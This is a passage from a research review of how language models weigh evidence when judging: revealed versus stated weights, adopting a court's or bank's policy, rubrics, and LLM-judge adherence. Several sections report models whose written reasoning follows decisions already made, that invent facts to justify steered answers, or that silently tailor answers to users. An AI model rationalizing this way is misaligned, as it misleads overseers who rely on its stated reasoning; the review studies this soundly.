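| | Recognised the better source (%) | Effect of sources' records | Effect of independence | Effect of event time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
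| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.7 | 99.8 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100.0 | 88.3 | 26.9 | 87.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0 | 73.0 | 18.3 | 58.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8 | 33.0 | 55.0 | 25.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 6.3 | 70.2 | 68.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 44.2 |

Qwen3.8-27B could nearly always identify which source had the better record, but swapping the records had no effect on its choices. If asked for criteria, it could easily list reliability and then not use it to choose.

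A cue's effect on a choice depends on the other evidence, so these effects are not fixed weights. Independence moved GPT-6 Sol's choices by 0.7 points in the test shown in the table, but by 42.3 points in another test that arranged the reports differently. When one cue has already made a choice nearly certain, another cue can show little effect.

A model may also judge that a fact is true and deliberately give it no weight. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) asked 12 models about two patients who needed the same kidney, one of whom had drunk heavily, smoked, used drugs or eaten badly. The models held patients responsible for such behaviour about as much as people did (average ratings of 4.43 and 4.42 out of 5). But most people gave the kidney to the patient without that history, while the models tended to choose at random and said that deciding by behaviour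 would be unfair.

Extended reasoning raised the responsibility ratings in most model families but, if anything, made random allocation more common. The results were similar whether the models answered all the questions in one conversation or each question separately, so stating a view about responsibility did not noticeably change the decision. The models' criterion was fairness, so they did not fail to follow their stated criteria. But the results show that a researcher must ask how much a cue should count, as well as whether it is present or relevant.

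### Text that changes which cues count

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether added text could change how three Qwen models used the evidence. They added irrelevant text of matched length, the relevant facts restated in prose, the same facts in a structured record, or that record with a rule for weighing evidence. The table gives the effects, in percentage points, for two 27-billion-parameter models. Some figures are calculated from the differences they report.

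| Text added to the prompt | Sources' records, Qwen3.5 | Sources' records, Qwen3.6 | Order of presentation, Qwen3.5 | Order of presentation, Qwen3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 4.6 | 41.8 | 26.7 |
| Irrelevant material | 0.2 | 0.8 | 16.0 | 11.7 |
| Facts in prose | 25.6 | 13.6 | 6.6 | 3.3 |
| Facts in a structured record | 25.2 | 17.8 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Structured record and rule | 64.4 | 65.0 | 1.7 | 1.4 |

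The sources' records had little influence until the added text restated the facts, and had far more once it included the rule. Irrelevant text did not increase their influence, so the content of the added text was responsible. But irrelevant text did more than halve the influence of report order. Without the irrelevant text as a control, a researcher would have credited the restated facts with the whole improvement.

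Greater consistency cannot explain these results. In Qwen3.5-27B, adding the rule to the structured record raised the effect of the sources' records by 39.2 points and lowered the effect of event time by 11.8 points. A rule that only made the model more consistent should not have weakened its response to a cue it already used.

The effect of the added texts also depended on the model. In the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, none of them raised the effect of the sources' records above 0.6 points, although the model identified the better source 87.2% of the time. The rule made the model more sensitive to whether reports came from independent evidence, raising that effect from 36.2 to 58.2 points.

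This is the best evidence that text in a model's context can reweight cues, and the experiment includes unrelated text for comparison, which Goli and Singh's did not. But the researchers, rather than the model, wrote the added text. A model that ignores a source's record might never write a rule telling itself to consider it, and might not follow its own rule as closely as one in the prompt. The restated facts also differ from criteria because they describe the case rather than how to judge it. The next section covers whether models adopt weights that other people give them.

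### Writing criteria, weights and scores

*What If Chain-of-Thought Is Not Enough?* (Jansen, 2026) comes closer to self-written criteria. Jansen used examples from Qwen3.5-27B to train Qwen3.5 models of five sizes to reason in a fixed format before recommending something. The model states the question, lists the options and the criteria, and gives each criterion a weight. It then scores every option on every criterion, multiplies the scores by the weights and recommends the option with the highest total.

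The table shows how often each model did all the calculations correctly on 100 test questions, and how often another AI model preferred its answer to that of the same model without the training.

| Model size (billions of parameters) | All calculations correct | Preferred to the untrained version |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2 | 98 |
| 2 | 15 | 87 |
| 4 | 65 | 82 |
| 9 | 87 | 79 |
| 27 | 95 | 61 |

The smallest model improved most, even though it almost never applied its own weights correctly, so correct weighting can't be the main reason for its better answers. The training also taught it to imitate answers written by a much larger model, which could account for the improvement. Testing this would require training another model on the same answers without the criteria.

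Correct calculations would not show how much each fact matters either, because the model produces the scores as well as the weights. Suppose the hiring model scores applicants from 0 to 10 on each cue and applies its stated weights of 60, 30 and 10 percent perfectly. If a famous school leads it to score an applicant's skills one point too high, the total rises by 0.6, as much as it would from six extra points for prestige. Prestige then has far more influence than the stated 10%. To detect this, a researcher would need to vary the facts of the cases and estimate the weights from the recommendations. Jansen's evaluation instead measured the calculations and the quality of the answers.

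*Open Rubric System* (2026) describes a judge that also states criteria and weights before scoring, but a program outside the model combines the results. The judge performs better when it writes the criteria after comparing the two answers than when it writes them from the user's request alone. Comparing the answers first may make the criteria more relevant, but it also lets the judge choose criteria that suit the answer it already favours.

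Models can even give more weight to a cue outside the criteria when the prompt names criteria. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, padded one of two summaries with redundant text and had five small LLM judges compare the pair. Padding shifted the judges' choices towards the longer summary by 4 to 11 percentage points when they gave a direct verdict, and by 9 to 14 when the prompt told them to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. The judges may have mistaken padding for completeness. When they had to quote evidence for each criterion before scoring, the shift was at most 2 points, though they also declared more ties.

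Three problems weaken this comparison. The researchers supplied the criteria, and they gave no confidence intervals. They also say the criteria-based judges wrote notes before the verdict, but in the prompt they print, they ask for the verdict first and the explanation second. So the judges may have decided after reading the criteria but before writing anything about them.

### Does the verdict depend on the text?

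Experiments can test whether a model has already settled on an answer before it writes its chain of thought, the reasoning that precedes the answer. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, trained simple classifiers (probes) to predict a model's final answer from its internal states just before it began to reason. They tested five small models on four kinds of yes-or-no question. They scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

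The AUC was at least 0.993 in every model for questions about whether social behaviour was acceptable, so the answers were effectively fixed before the models wrote anything. It was only 0.69 to 0.88 for logic problems, where written reasoning also helped most. Gemma 2 9B solved 65.4% of the logic problems without reasoning and 89.6% with it. If the same is true of judging, written text should matter more when a verdict requires several steps than when it rests on a quick impression.

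Cox and colleagues then replaced the model's reasoning with an ellipsis, which changed at most 20% of the answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Replacing it with reasoning that supported the wrong answer often did change the answer. When the task was to decide whether a statement contained an anachronism, this happened more than half the time in every model. A model may therefore not need its own reasoning to reach an answer, but still follow different reasoning when given it. If judges behave the same way, an experiment that tested only the effect of giving a judge another judge's criteria would exaggerate how much a judge's own criteria matter.

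The researchers could also change answers by pushing a model's internal states towards "yes" or "no" as it reasoned. The model sometimes invented facts to fit the new answer, claiming for example that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found something similar in models trained to reason at length. Before a model wrote any reasoning, they could sometimes predict whether it would use a tool. Altering its internal states reversed 7% to 79% of these decisions, depending on the model and the test, and the model often justified the reversal in its reasoning.

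This is good evidence that written reasoning can come after a decision, but it doesn't apply directly to criteria written in advance, because the model in these experiments had already read the question when it started writing. Cox and colleagues also used small models, and the steering changed few answers when they repeated it on a model trained to reason.

*Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) reports that adding other people's arguments to a question changed how plausible models found the possible answers, and that arguments against an answer had more effect than arguments for it. Changing the criteria sometimes has surprisingly little effect. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), researchers reversed the meaning of a criterion for judging answers to health questions. This should have reversed the verdict, but did so in only 16.8% of cases with answers from Gemma and 32.2% with answers from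 Llama.

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) compared five leading models with reasoning turned on and off, except for Gemini, whose reasoning was set to its lowest level instead of off. Reasoning changed the ethical theory that a model said it was applying more often than it changed the verdict. Across 100 moral dilemmas, the stated theory changed in 9% to 19% of cases, depending on the model, and the usual verdict changed in 1% to 9%.

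Some of the changes in both the verdict and the named theory must be noise. When Madur ran the same model three times in the same mode, the verdict varied in up to 7 of the 100 dilemmas and the named theory in 4 to 22. The theory also had more room to change, because it had six possible values and the verdict had two. A stable verdict doesn't prove that the weights are stable. All five models agreed on 79 of the dilemmas before any reasoning, and in cases that clear, a moderate change in the weights might not change the verdict.

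### Cues that the text leaves out

A cue can affect a model's verdict without its influence appearing in the written reasoning. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) asked 15 open models questions on which people disagree and also gave them information about the user's views, such as a political leaning. When an answer matched the user's preference, they checked whether the reasoning included a decision to tailor the answer to the user.

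Every model recorded such decisions more often when the preference was explicit than when the model had to infer it from material such as emails. Every model also recorded them more often when the information was in the user's message than when it came from a tool, such as a search of the user's files. The difference between messages and tools ranged from 0.08 to 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Gema and colleagues did not test whether the written reasoning caused the answers, and some answers would have matched the user's preference by chance. But their results suggest that counting the cues a model mentions is a poor way to tell which ones it used, and that the size of the error depends on where the cue appears.

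A cue can affect a model's answer by changing its written reasoning, even if the reasoning never mentions the cue. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) separates a hint's direct effect on the answer from its indirect effect through the written reasoning. Similarly, a hiring model that has seen an applicant's famous school might write criteria that favour the applicant's other strengths. The school's prestige would then influence the verdict through criteria that don't mention it.

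### What a model represents and what it uses

Laubrock's study suggests where in a model such changes might happen. It extends the lens model by dividing the judge's half into encoding, where the model forms an internal representation of the cues, and readout, where it turns that representation into an answer. A cue could have little influence because the model never represented it, or because the readout didn't use it.

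Laubrock compared six open models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a model into an assistant. The models had to say whether German texts were written by people or AI. Probes of the models' internal states could distinguish the two kinds of text well, but the models could not do so in their answers, and they often rated the human texts as more likely to be AI. On average, post-training made the answers worse.

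The pattern was the opposite for the truth of negated statements. Probes could tell true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model, but several models did not use this information in their answers until after post-training. In both tasks, the internal states that carried the change from the middle layers onwards were mostly those for the question and the start of the answer, which come after the text, rather than those for the text itself.

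Criteria written between a case and a verdict occupy the same part of the sequence, so they could plausibly change how a model uses the information it already has about a case without changing that information. Zhang and colleagues' results fit this idea, because their models already identified the better source before the added text made them rely on it. But Laubrock changed the models' training, not their criteria, so the connection is only a hypothesis.

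Correcting the readout for one kind of case can also make it worse for another. When Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to a model's training data, its answers improved on newspaper articles and textbook summaries but became systematically wrong on chat messages. A list of criteria could likewise help with some kinds of case and hurt with others, so researchers should test it on more than one kind.

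### A comparison without criteria

It is hard to create a comparison condition in which the model writes no criteria, because a model may write out its reasoning without being asked. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 published comparisons between direct answers and answers after written reasoning. In 16 of them, nothing stopped the models from writing out their reasoning in the "direct" condition too.

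Comparing written reasoning with answers from a model that was only asked to answer directly can hide most of the effect of reasoning. In that comparison, the most accurate of 36 models gained only 2.7 percentage points from written reasoning. The gain was 16.0 points when researchers forced a direct answer by starting it for the model and cutting it off after a few words.

A judge in a "no criteria" condition could still write criteria in its reasoning without being asked. It might then weigh cues the same way in both conditions because it had stated criteria in both. The leading models no longer let users turn reasoning off, so a clean comparison may only be possible with open models, where researchers can force an immediate verdict. The result might not hold for models that always reason first.

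## Does a model adopt weights that someone else gives it?

Supplied weights are easier to study than self-written ones because the researcher knows which policy the prompt describes and can measure how far the model's revealed weights move towards it. Brehmer and Qvarnström found that people can roughly follow supplied weights for two labelled cues. In *Whose Alignment?*, Weller and Barkett (2026) gave language models the harder task of adopting the whole policy of a court or a bank.

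Weller and Barkett fitted a logistic regression to the organisation's past decisions and another to each model's decisions on the same cases. They then computed the cosine between the two sets of weights. Each model judged the cases without guidance, after reading a description of the organisation's weights, and after getting feedback on how its own weights differed from them. The description called the cues with the largest weights strong indicators and the others moderate or weak.

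### A court's policy

Weller and Barkett used 1,000 decisions by the European Court of Human Rights about the right to a fair trial. The court had found a violation in half of them. GPT-5.4-mini coded each case on 45 yes-or-no cues about matters such as delay, legal counsel and the integrity of the tribunal. Ten models then decided the cases.

Without guidance, the models' cosine similarity with the court ranged from −0.211 for GPT-5.4-nano to 0.844 for GPT-5.4-mini. Six models scored 0.59 or higher, and the other four scored near or below zero. Neither a model's price nor its general benchmark results predicted its score. Models with higher scores also agreed with the court's decisions more often (correlation of 0.85 across all models and conditions).

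Eight of the ten models moved closer to the court's weights when given a description of them. That count alone is only suggestive, because eight or more would move closer about 5% of the time even if the description had no effect. But three of the gains were statistically significant, and two of those were very large. GPT-5.4-nano's agreement with the court's weights rose by 0.906, to about 0.70, and Claude Haiku 4.5's rose by 0.682, from −0.057 to about 0.63. The third gain, for MiniMax M2.7, was 0.176.

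Greater consistency could raise a cosine only indirectly, because erratic verdicts produce noisy weight estimates, which rarely resemble anyone's policy. An increase as large as 0.9 from a negative starting point is still good evidence that the model changed how it weighs evidence.

GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini gained only 0.045 each, which Weller and Barkett attribute to a ceiling effect. These models already weighed the cues much as the court did, so the description could improve them only slightly. A ceiling can't explain the results for Mistral Large and DeepSeek-v3.2, which started at 0.083 and 0.062. They had almost as much room to improve as Claude Haiku, but neither improved significantly.

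The models' training may also have covered a good deal of fair-trial law, so the description could have prompted them to use what they had already learned instead of giving them a new policy. A researcher could test this by describing a made-up court with different priorities. If the models' weights moved towards that court's priorities, the models would be following the description itself.

### Feedback on a model's own weights

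In the feedback condition, Weller and Barkett summarised how each model's weights differed from the court's across all the cases, and told the model to correct itself. Six of the ten models moved closer to the court's weights, which is little better than chance. Claude Haiku gained 0.755, slightly more than it had gained from the description. Grok 4.1 Fast moved away from the court by a statistically significant 0.346, from 0.842 to about 0.50.

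Showing people their own weights also seems to help them little, perhaps because they have nothing to compare the weights with. The feedback here avoided that problem by comparing the model's weights with the court's. But a model told that it gives delay too little weight must still work out how much more to give it, and it can't see its own weights change. A model that starts close to the target can easily overshoot. Describing the target may be safer because the instruction stays the same whatever weights the model starts with.

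### A bank's policy

For the bank, Weller and Barkett used the German Credit Dataset, which describes 1,000 loan applicants by 20 cues and labels each one a good or bad risk. They tested five of the ten models and analysed a sample of 600 applicants with equal numbers of good and bad ratings. The table shows how closely the models' weights matched the bank's.

| | Rated good without guidance (%) | Cosine without guidance | Cosine after description | Cosine after feedback |
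|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.2 | 0.057 | 0.063 | 0.111 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 68.0 | −0.033 | 0.207 | −0.082 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 50.5 | −0.246 | −0.056 | −0.152 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 37.5 | −0.043 | 0.076 | – |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 5.5 | 0.025 | 0.117 | 0.016 |

The description moved every model towards the bank's policy, but none came close to it. Feedback moved two models closer and two further away. Grok has no result for feedback. It was told that it approved fewer applicants than the bank, which had approved 70%, and it then approved 99.5%. That left too few rejections for a regression to estimate its weights.

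Even without guidance, DeepSeek rated only 33 of the 600 applicants as good, and Claude Haiku rated 55 as good. Those are small numbers for estimating the weights of 20 cues, many of which have several categories, so some of the cosines near zero may reflect noisy estimates as well as different policies.

### Sex and foreign-worker status

The bank's ratings depended partly on attributes that anti-discrimination law now protects. Weller and Barkett measured the weight each policy gave to an attribute, on a scale from 0 to 1. The bank's policy gave 0.16 to a cue that combines sex with marital status and 0.13 to whether the applicant was a foreign worker, close to its weights for housing (0.16) and length of employment (0.17). Without guidance, the models gave the two protected attributes average weights of 0.08 and 0.11.

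After reading the description, the models relied much more on ordinary signs of risk. The average weight of the applicant's checking account rose from 0.18 to 0.35, the loan's duration from 0.06 to 0.18, and its amount from 0.08 to 0.16. The weights of the protected attributes did not rise. The weight of foreign-worker status fell in four models, including from 0.15 to 0.03 in Claude Haiku and from 0.12 to 0.02 in GPT-5.4-mini, and stayed at 0.08 in Grok. The average weight of sex and marital status went from 0.08 to 0.07.

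Part of the decline occurs because the weights are relative, so when some grow, the rest must shrink. The growth in the weights of the three risk cues would alone lower the others by roughly 8%, enough to explain the change for sex and marital status. What the description implied about that cue therefore seems to have had no effect on the models. The weight on foreign-worker status fell from an average of 0.11 to about 0.05, which is too large a drop to explain this way.

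Weller and Barkett suggest that the models had learned that sex and nationality should not affect credit decisions, and that this knowledge competed with the description. But the models might instead have adopted the bank's largest weights and neglected the rest. Housing and length of employment could help distinguish these explanations, because the bank weighed them about as heavily as the protected attributes and there is no moral objection to using them. If the models' weights on these two factors moved up towards the bank's, the models were treating the protected attributes differently. Weller and Barkett leave it to future work to determine whether the resistance was specific to protected attributes.

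The labels the models gave for each cue's importance would have been misleading. Claude Haiku rated foreign-worker status "high" in 56.8% of cases, but once it had read the description, its decisions relied on that cue less than the bank's did. An auditor who read only the labels might accuse it of discrimination that its decisions hardly showed.

### Why the court's policy was easier to adopt

Weller and Barkett's main explanation for the difference between the court and bank results is how legitimate each policy is. The court's policy reflects published legal doctrine, which models can learn in training, and a description of the policy can reinforce what they learned. The bank's policy mixes real signs of risk with social judgements that the law has since partly rejected. They propose testing this explanation on clinical guidelines, hiring rubrics and auditing standards, because the court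 and the bank differ in too many ways to isolate one cause.

The legitimacy of the target would explain why the models did not adopt the bank's weights for sex and nationality. It doesn't explain why their cosines stayed so low after they had given much more weight to checking accounts and loan duration, which are uncontroversial. The models may have given more weight to the right cues but interpreted many of them in the opposite way to the bank. That would lower the cosine, which depends on direction, without affecting the measure of reliance, which ignores it. For example, a model that treats a long loan as a good sign can rely on loan duration as much as a bank that treats it as a bad one. The models' accuracy fits this explanation, since GPT-5.4-nano without guidance agreed with the bank on 44.2% of applicants, when guessing would have given 50%.

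The way the researchers coded the cues may have made such errors more likely for the bank. A long delay in a trial plainly counts towards a violation, so a model told that delay is a strong indicator can infer which way to weigh it. But describing housing as a moderate indicator leaves out which kind of housing the bank preferred. When the directions are obvious, a model can also reach a high cosine without closely matching the sizes of the weights.

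The credit task was also difficult for the models. None agreed with the bank on more than 54% of applicants, while the regression agreed on 71.5%. Weller and Barkett acknowledge that this difficulty may partly explain why the models did not adopt the bank's policy.

Researchers could learn more by giving the same model many different policies for the same task. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) uses 23 sets of intended weights, written as instructions like those a user might give. Some describe a dislike of inequality and others a liking for it. If models adopted both kinds equally readily, moral objection would be an unlikely reason for failing to adopt a policy.

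### Naming criteria without weights

Most rubrics list criteria but not how much each should count. Cao and colleagues tested how such rubrics affect the revealed weights of four judges. For each of 17 data sources, they fitted target weights on 87 attributes to predict the preferred answer, then wrote a rubric from the six attributes with the largest weights. The table shows how closely each judge's weights matched the target before and after it received the rubric. The last column gives the match for a formula that used only those six attributes.

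| | Cosine without rubric | Cosine with rubric | Cosine of six-attribute formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.60 |

Two judges moved well towards the target, one barely moved, and the smallest moved slightly away. The smallest judge's agreement with the preferred answers still rose by 3 percentage points, which Cao and colleagues take as evidence that a judge can predict better without its weights moving closer to the target. But under the formula, a judge that followed only the six criteria would not score much above 0.57, because the target also gives weight to the other 81 attributes. The smallest judge might therefore have followed its rubric quite faithfully and still become less similar to the full policy.

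A rubric may also change how a judge compares the answers on each attribute. Cao and colleagues estimated the weights from attribute comparisons the judges had made without the rubric. Those comparisons predicted the verdicts of all four judges less well once the judges had the rubric, by about 3 percentage points. Reading "clarity" in a rubric might change which answer a judge considers clearer, and this would appear in the regression as a change in weights. Cao and colleagues propose repeating the attribute comparisons with the rubric in the prompt, which would separate the two effects.

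### Numbers and exact rules

If words are too vague, numerical weights might work better. In *RLIE*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) had language models write rules for six tasks, such as spotting fake reviews and predicting which of two tweets people would share more. A logistic regression then learned a weight for each rule. The researchers compared models given only the rules with models given the rules and weights. They also applied the weights directly with a formula.

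Adding the weights to the prompt lowered accuracy in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and task, and raised it in five. The formula was more accurate than the model given the rules and weights in 17 of the 18. Yang and colleagues conclude that models have trouble using numerical weights. But their experiment measured accuracy, so the models might have changed their weights in the right direction and lost accuracy for another reason. The weights were also hard to interpret. In one set of rules for headlines, the two active rules had weights of 0.039 and 0.005. The first counts nearly eight times as much as the second, but a reader could easily dismiss both as negligible.

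Models can follow an exact rule when they have room to reason. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) gave judges the results of comparing two answers on five criteria and a rule for combining those results. An answer won if it was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If each answer was better on at least one criterion, the judge had to declare the result undetermined. The rule explicitly banned weights, priorities and majority votes.

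Six open models, running without reasoning, correctly handled every case with a clear winner or a tie, but they chose a winner in 9% to 81% of the 1,345 cases with conflicting criteria. Pan and colleagues then swapped the order of the answers and found 577 choices that did not depend on position. All 577 went to the answer that was better on more criteria. Three models tested with reasoning turned on broke the rule only twice in 9,720 judgements of conflicting criteria.

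Judges that followed the rule could still reach the wrong verdict when they had to assess the criteria themselves. Pan and colleagues used 23 pairs of answers for which four human raters agreed that each answer was better on at least one criterion, so the correct verdict was "undetermined". Four judges with reasoning still chose a winner, at rates ranging from 16 of 45 usable judgements to 25 of 29. In every such case, the judge had assessed one answer as better on some criteria and worse on none, so its verdict followed the rule.

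### Moving the threshold

*High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) comes closest to giving models a numerical weight and checking whether their behaviour matches it. The prompt stated how many times worse it is to miss an emergency than to refer a patient unnecessarily. The study then calculated the ratio implied by each model's decisions on 1,248 variants of triage cases, using the model's own estimates of how likely an emergency was.

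If missing an emergency is c times as bad as an unnecessary referral, a model that minimises the expected cost should refer a patient when the probability of an emergency exceeds

1 / (1 + c)

A ratio of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, a ratio of 100 a threshold of about 1%, and a ratio of 0.1 a threshold of about 91%. The thresholds of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 consistently moved in the intended direction, but by less than the prompt specified, especially at extreme ratios such as 0.1 and 100. The models may tend to avoid sending nearly everyone to hospital or nearly everyone home. Extreme thresholds are also the hardest to measure, because detecting a threshold of 1% requires patients whose estimated risk is close to 1%.

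This ratio sets only how readily a model refers patients, so a model could follow it perfectly without reweighting any cue.

Detailed instructions can shift a model's threshold for accepting an answer even when they don't ask it to be stricter or more lenient. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, gave ten models the correct answers to 600 difficult questions and had them judge whether other answers were correct. They measured leniency as the share of a judge's errors in which it accepted a wrong answer. Leniency was 81.3% with a minimal prompt and 52.4% with a long one that included principles, steps and worked examples. Nine of the ten models became stricter with the long prompt, while accuracy hardly changed.

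This shift comes from a small number of verdicts. The judges were 96.5% accurate on average, or about 21 errors in 600. At that rate, a judge with the minimal prompt would accept 17 wrong answers and reject 4 right ones, while a judge with the long prompt would accept 11 wrong answers and reject 10 right ones. The accuracy figures are also stable partly because Vaugrante and Hagendorff counted the judges' shared verdict as correct whenever at least 90% of their 60 set-ups agreed.

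A stricter threshold would produce this pattern, but so might a judge's use of a new cue. The long prompt told judges to check the reasoning behind an answer as well as the final result, and to reject the whole answer if they found one critical error. A judge that followed this instruction would start rejecting answers that reached the right result by faulty reasoning. It would look stricter because it was giving weight to the reasoning, which it had previously ignored. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need answers in which the final result and the quality of the reasoning vary independently.

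## Once the criteria are written down, does the verdict follow from them?

LLM judges often score each criterion before giving an overall verdict, so researchers can check whether the verdict agrees with the scores. For example, a judge might rate one answer as more correct and more complete than another, but still prefer the other answer.

### Schematic adherence

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, introduced a measure called schematic adherence, the share of variance in a judge's overall verdicts that its own criterion scores explain. They fitted the regression

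o = β₀ + β₁f₁ + β₂f₂ + … + βₖfₖ + ε

where o is the verdict, the fs are the judge's scores on the k criteria, and the βs are whatever weights predict the verdicts best. A second regression adds the square of each score and the product of each pair of scores. It can describe a judge that cares about style only when an answer is correct, which a plain weighted sum cannot. Schematic adherence is the higher of the two R² values. The second regression contains the first, so on the same data it always fits at least as well.

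This method predicts verdicts from the judge's own scores, whereas policy capturing predicts them from the facts of each case. High adherence means only that some fixed rule links the scores to the verdicts. A judge that scores a false answer as correct and then prefers it still counts as following its criteria. The regression also ignores any weights the judge has stated, so a judge that calls correctness the most important criterion but always decides on style would have perfect adherence.

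Feuer and colleagues tested four judges on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests in which a judge compares a model's answer with a baseline model's. The prompt defined five criteria: correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. The judge first scored one answer against the other on each criterion, with a short justification. It then considered how much each criterion should count for that request and gave its verdict. Both the scores and the verdict used a five-level scale, from one answer being much better to the other being much better.

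The table shows how much of the variance in the verdicts each regression explained. Where there are two figures, they come from comparisons of different sets of models.

| | Weighted sum (%) | With squares and products (%) | Unexplained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.3 | 73.8 | 26.2 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 51.8 | 55.4 | 44.6 |
| QwQ-32B, reasoning | 45.9 | 48.1 | 51.9 |
| QwQ-32B, no reasoning | 36.9, 37.6 | 39.4, 40.0 | 60.6, 60.0 |
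| DeepSeek-R1-32B, reasoning | 26.0 | 29.2 | 70.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, no reasoning | 10.1, 6.8 | 12.6, 9.5 | 87.4, 90.5 |

Without reasoning, DeepSeek-R1-32B gave verdicts that were only weakly related to the scores it had just written. Reasoning strengthened this relationship in both models that could use it, but the scores still left more than half of the variance in their verdicts unexplained. All four judge models are now old, so the results may not hold for current ones.

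### What the unexplained variance contains

Feuer and colleagues conclude that many judges do not apply rubrics as instructed. But a judge can follow its criteria and still have low schematic adherence.

One reason is that the judges were prompted to adapt their weights to each request. A judge that gives correctness more weight for a medical question and style more weight for a poem is following that instruction, but the difference appears as unexplained variance in a regression with one set of weights. In the earlier example of a judge whose three weights each moved up or down by 0.4 from case to case, 36% of the variance would be unexplained, even though the judge used only its three cues. Feuer and colleagues describe a way to estimate separate weights for different groups of questions, but their main figures use one set for all questions.

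Coarse scales also lower the figure. Suppose a judge's criterion scores follow a normal distribution and the judge always picks the answer with the higher weighted sum, without saying how much better that answer is. A linear regression would explain only 2/π, or about 64%, of the variance in these verdicts, and adding squares and products of the scores would not help. A five-level verdict loses less information than a two-way choice, unless the judge rarely uses the extreme levels or ties. Coarse criterion scores lose information too, because "better" can describe both a small advantage and a fairly large one.

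Some of the unexplained variance may be noise, because a judge can write the same scores twice and still give different verdicts. In a later paper, *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026) repeated every judgement five times to measure this variation separately. They still attribute the variance that the criteria leave unexplained to factors outside the rubric, although a regression cannot distinguish those factors from noise. Researchers could separate the two by fixing the criterion scores in the prompt and asking for the verdict many times.

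When Feuer and colleagues converted the individual verdicts into the benchmark's rankings of models, a weighted sum of the criteria explained 99.8% of the variance. They argue that the conversion hides real uncertainty. Noise and differences between questions also tend to average out over 500 requests, so noise or changing weights could play a large role in a judge's individual verdicts even if it ranks models in line with its criteria.

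Technical failures also contributed to the unexplained variance. For DeepSeek-R1-32B without reasoning, the researchers' software could not extract 13% to 17% of the criterion scores and recorded a tie for each one. If the verdicts had followed the scores perfectly in all other cases, these ties would have left only about a sixth of the variance unexplained. With reasoning, the failure rate fell to 8%, which may account for some of the improvement.

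The rest could come from considerations that the rubric doesn't list, which the next section discusses. Coarse scales and changing weights could plausibly explain all of the 26.2% for GPT-4o-mini. They are unlikely to explain 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B, whose verdicts must have been very noisy or depended heavily on something other than its scores.

### Scores that rise and fall together

Even when the scores predict the verdict well, they may not show which criteria mattered. Feuer and colleagues found rank correlations above 0.93 between scores on most pairs of criteria, although the prompt told the judges to keep the criteria separate. Conciseness scores were less correlated with the others, but they had little effect on the verdicts.

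If all five criteria correlated with each other at 0.93, the verdicts of a judge that used only style would correlate at 0.97 with those of a judge that weighed all five equally. As with correlated cues, a regression would then need more than 11 times as many cases to estimate the weights as precisely as it could with uncorrelated criteria.

Good answers are often good in several ways, so some of the correlation may reflect real differences between answers. The rest may be a halo effect, where an overall impression affects the rating of every quality. A judge that already favors an answer might score it highly on each criterion and then choose it. Its adherence would then be high even though its preference produced the scores. Writing the scores before the verdict doesn't rule this out, because a model's answer can be determined before it writes anything, as Cox and colleagues found for some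 kinds of question.

Halo effects are common in people too, but they are hard to compare with those of models. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured the correlation that remained between scores on different traits of student essays after a statistical model accounted for overall quality. This correlation averaged 0.26 across 12 LLM judges and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. For human raters, it ranged from 0.00 to 0.26 when they were analysed alone, but from 0.36 to 0.59 when the same people were analysed together with the LLM judges. The study concludes that halo figures from different analyses cannot be compared.

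Correlated criteria also complicate an earlier, well-known result. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) had judges score the same five criteria on the same benchmark, then correlated models' scores on each criterion with their overall scores. Averaged over four judges, the correlation was 0.999 for style, 0.963 for completeness, 0.881 for correctness, 0.727 for safety and 0.114 for conciseness.

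The researchers concluded that judges implicitly reweight the criteria in favour of style and completeness. Models that scored well on style also scored well overall, but that doesn't show that style caused the verdicts. These correlations also compare models' total scores, so they are weak evidence of how the judge weighed the criteria in a single comparison.

A second experiment in the 2024 study gives better evidence because it changed the answers. The researchers altered every answer from the best-performing model in one of four ways and had GPT-4o-mini judge the results. Making the vocabulary bland and repetitive lowered the model's score by 8%, and changing one important fact in each answer lowered it by 13%. Compressing the answers as much as possible lowered it by 63%, and rewriting them in an obnoxious, sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%.

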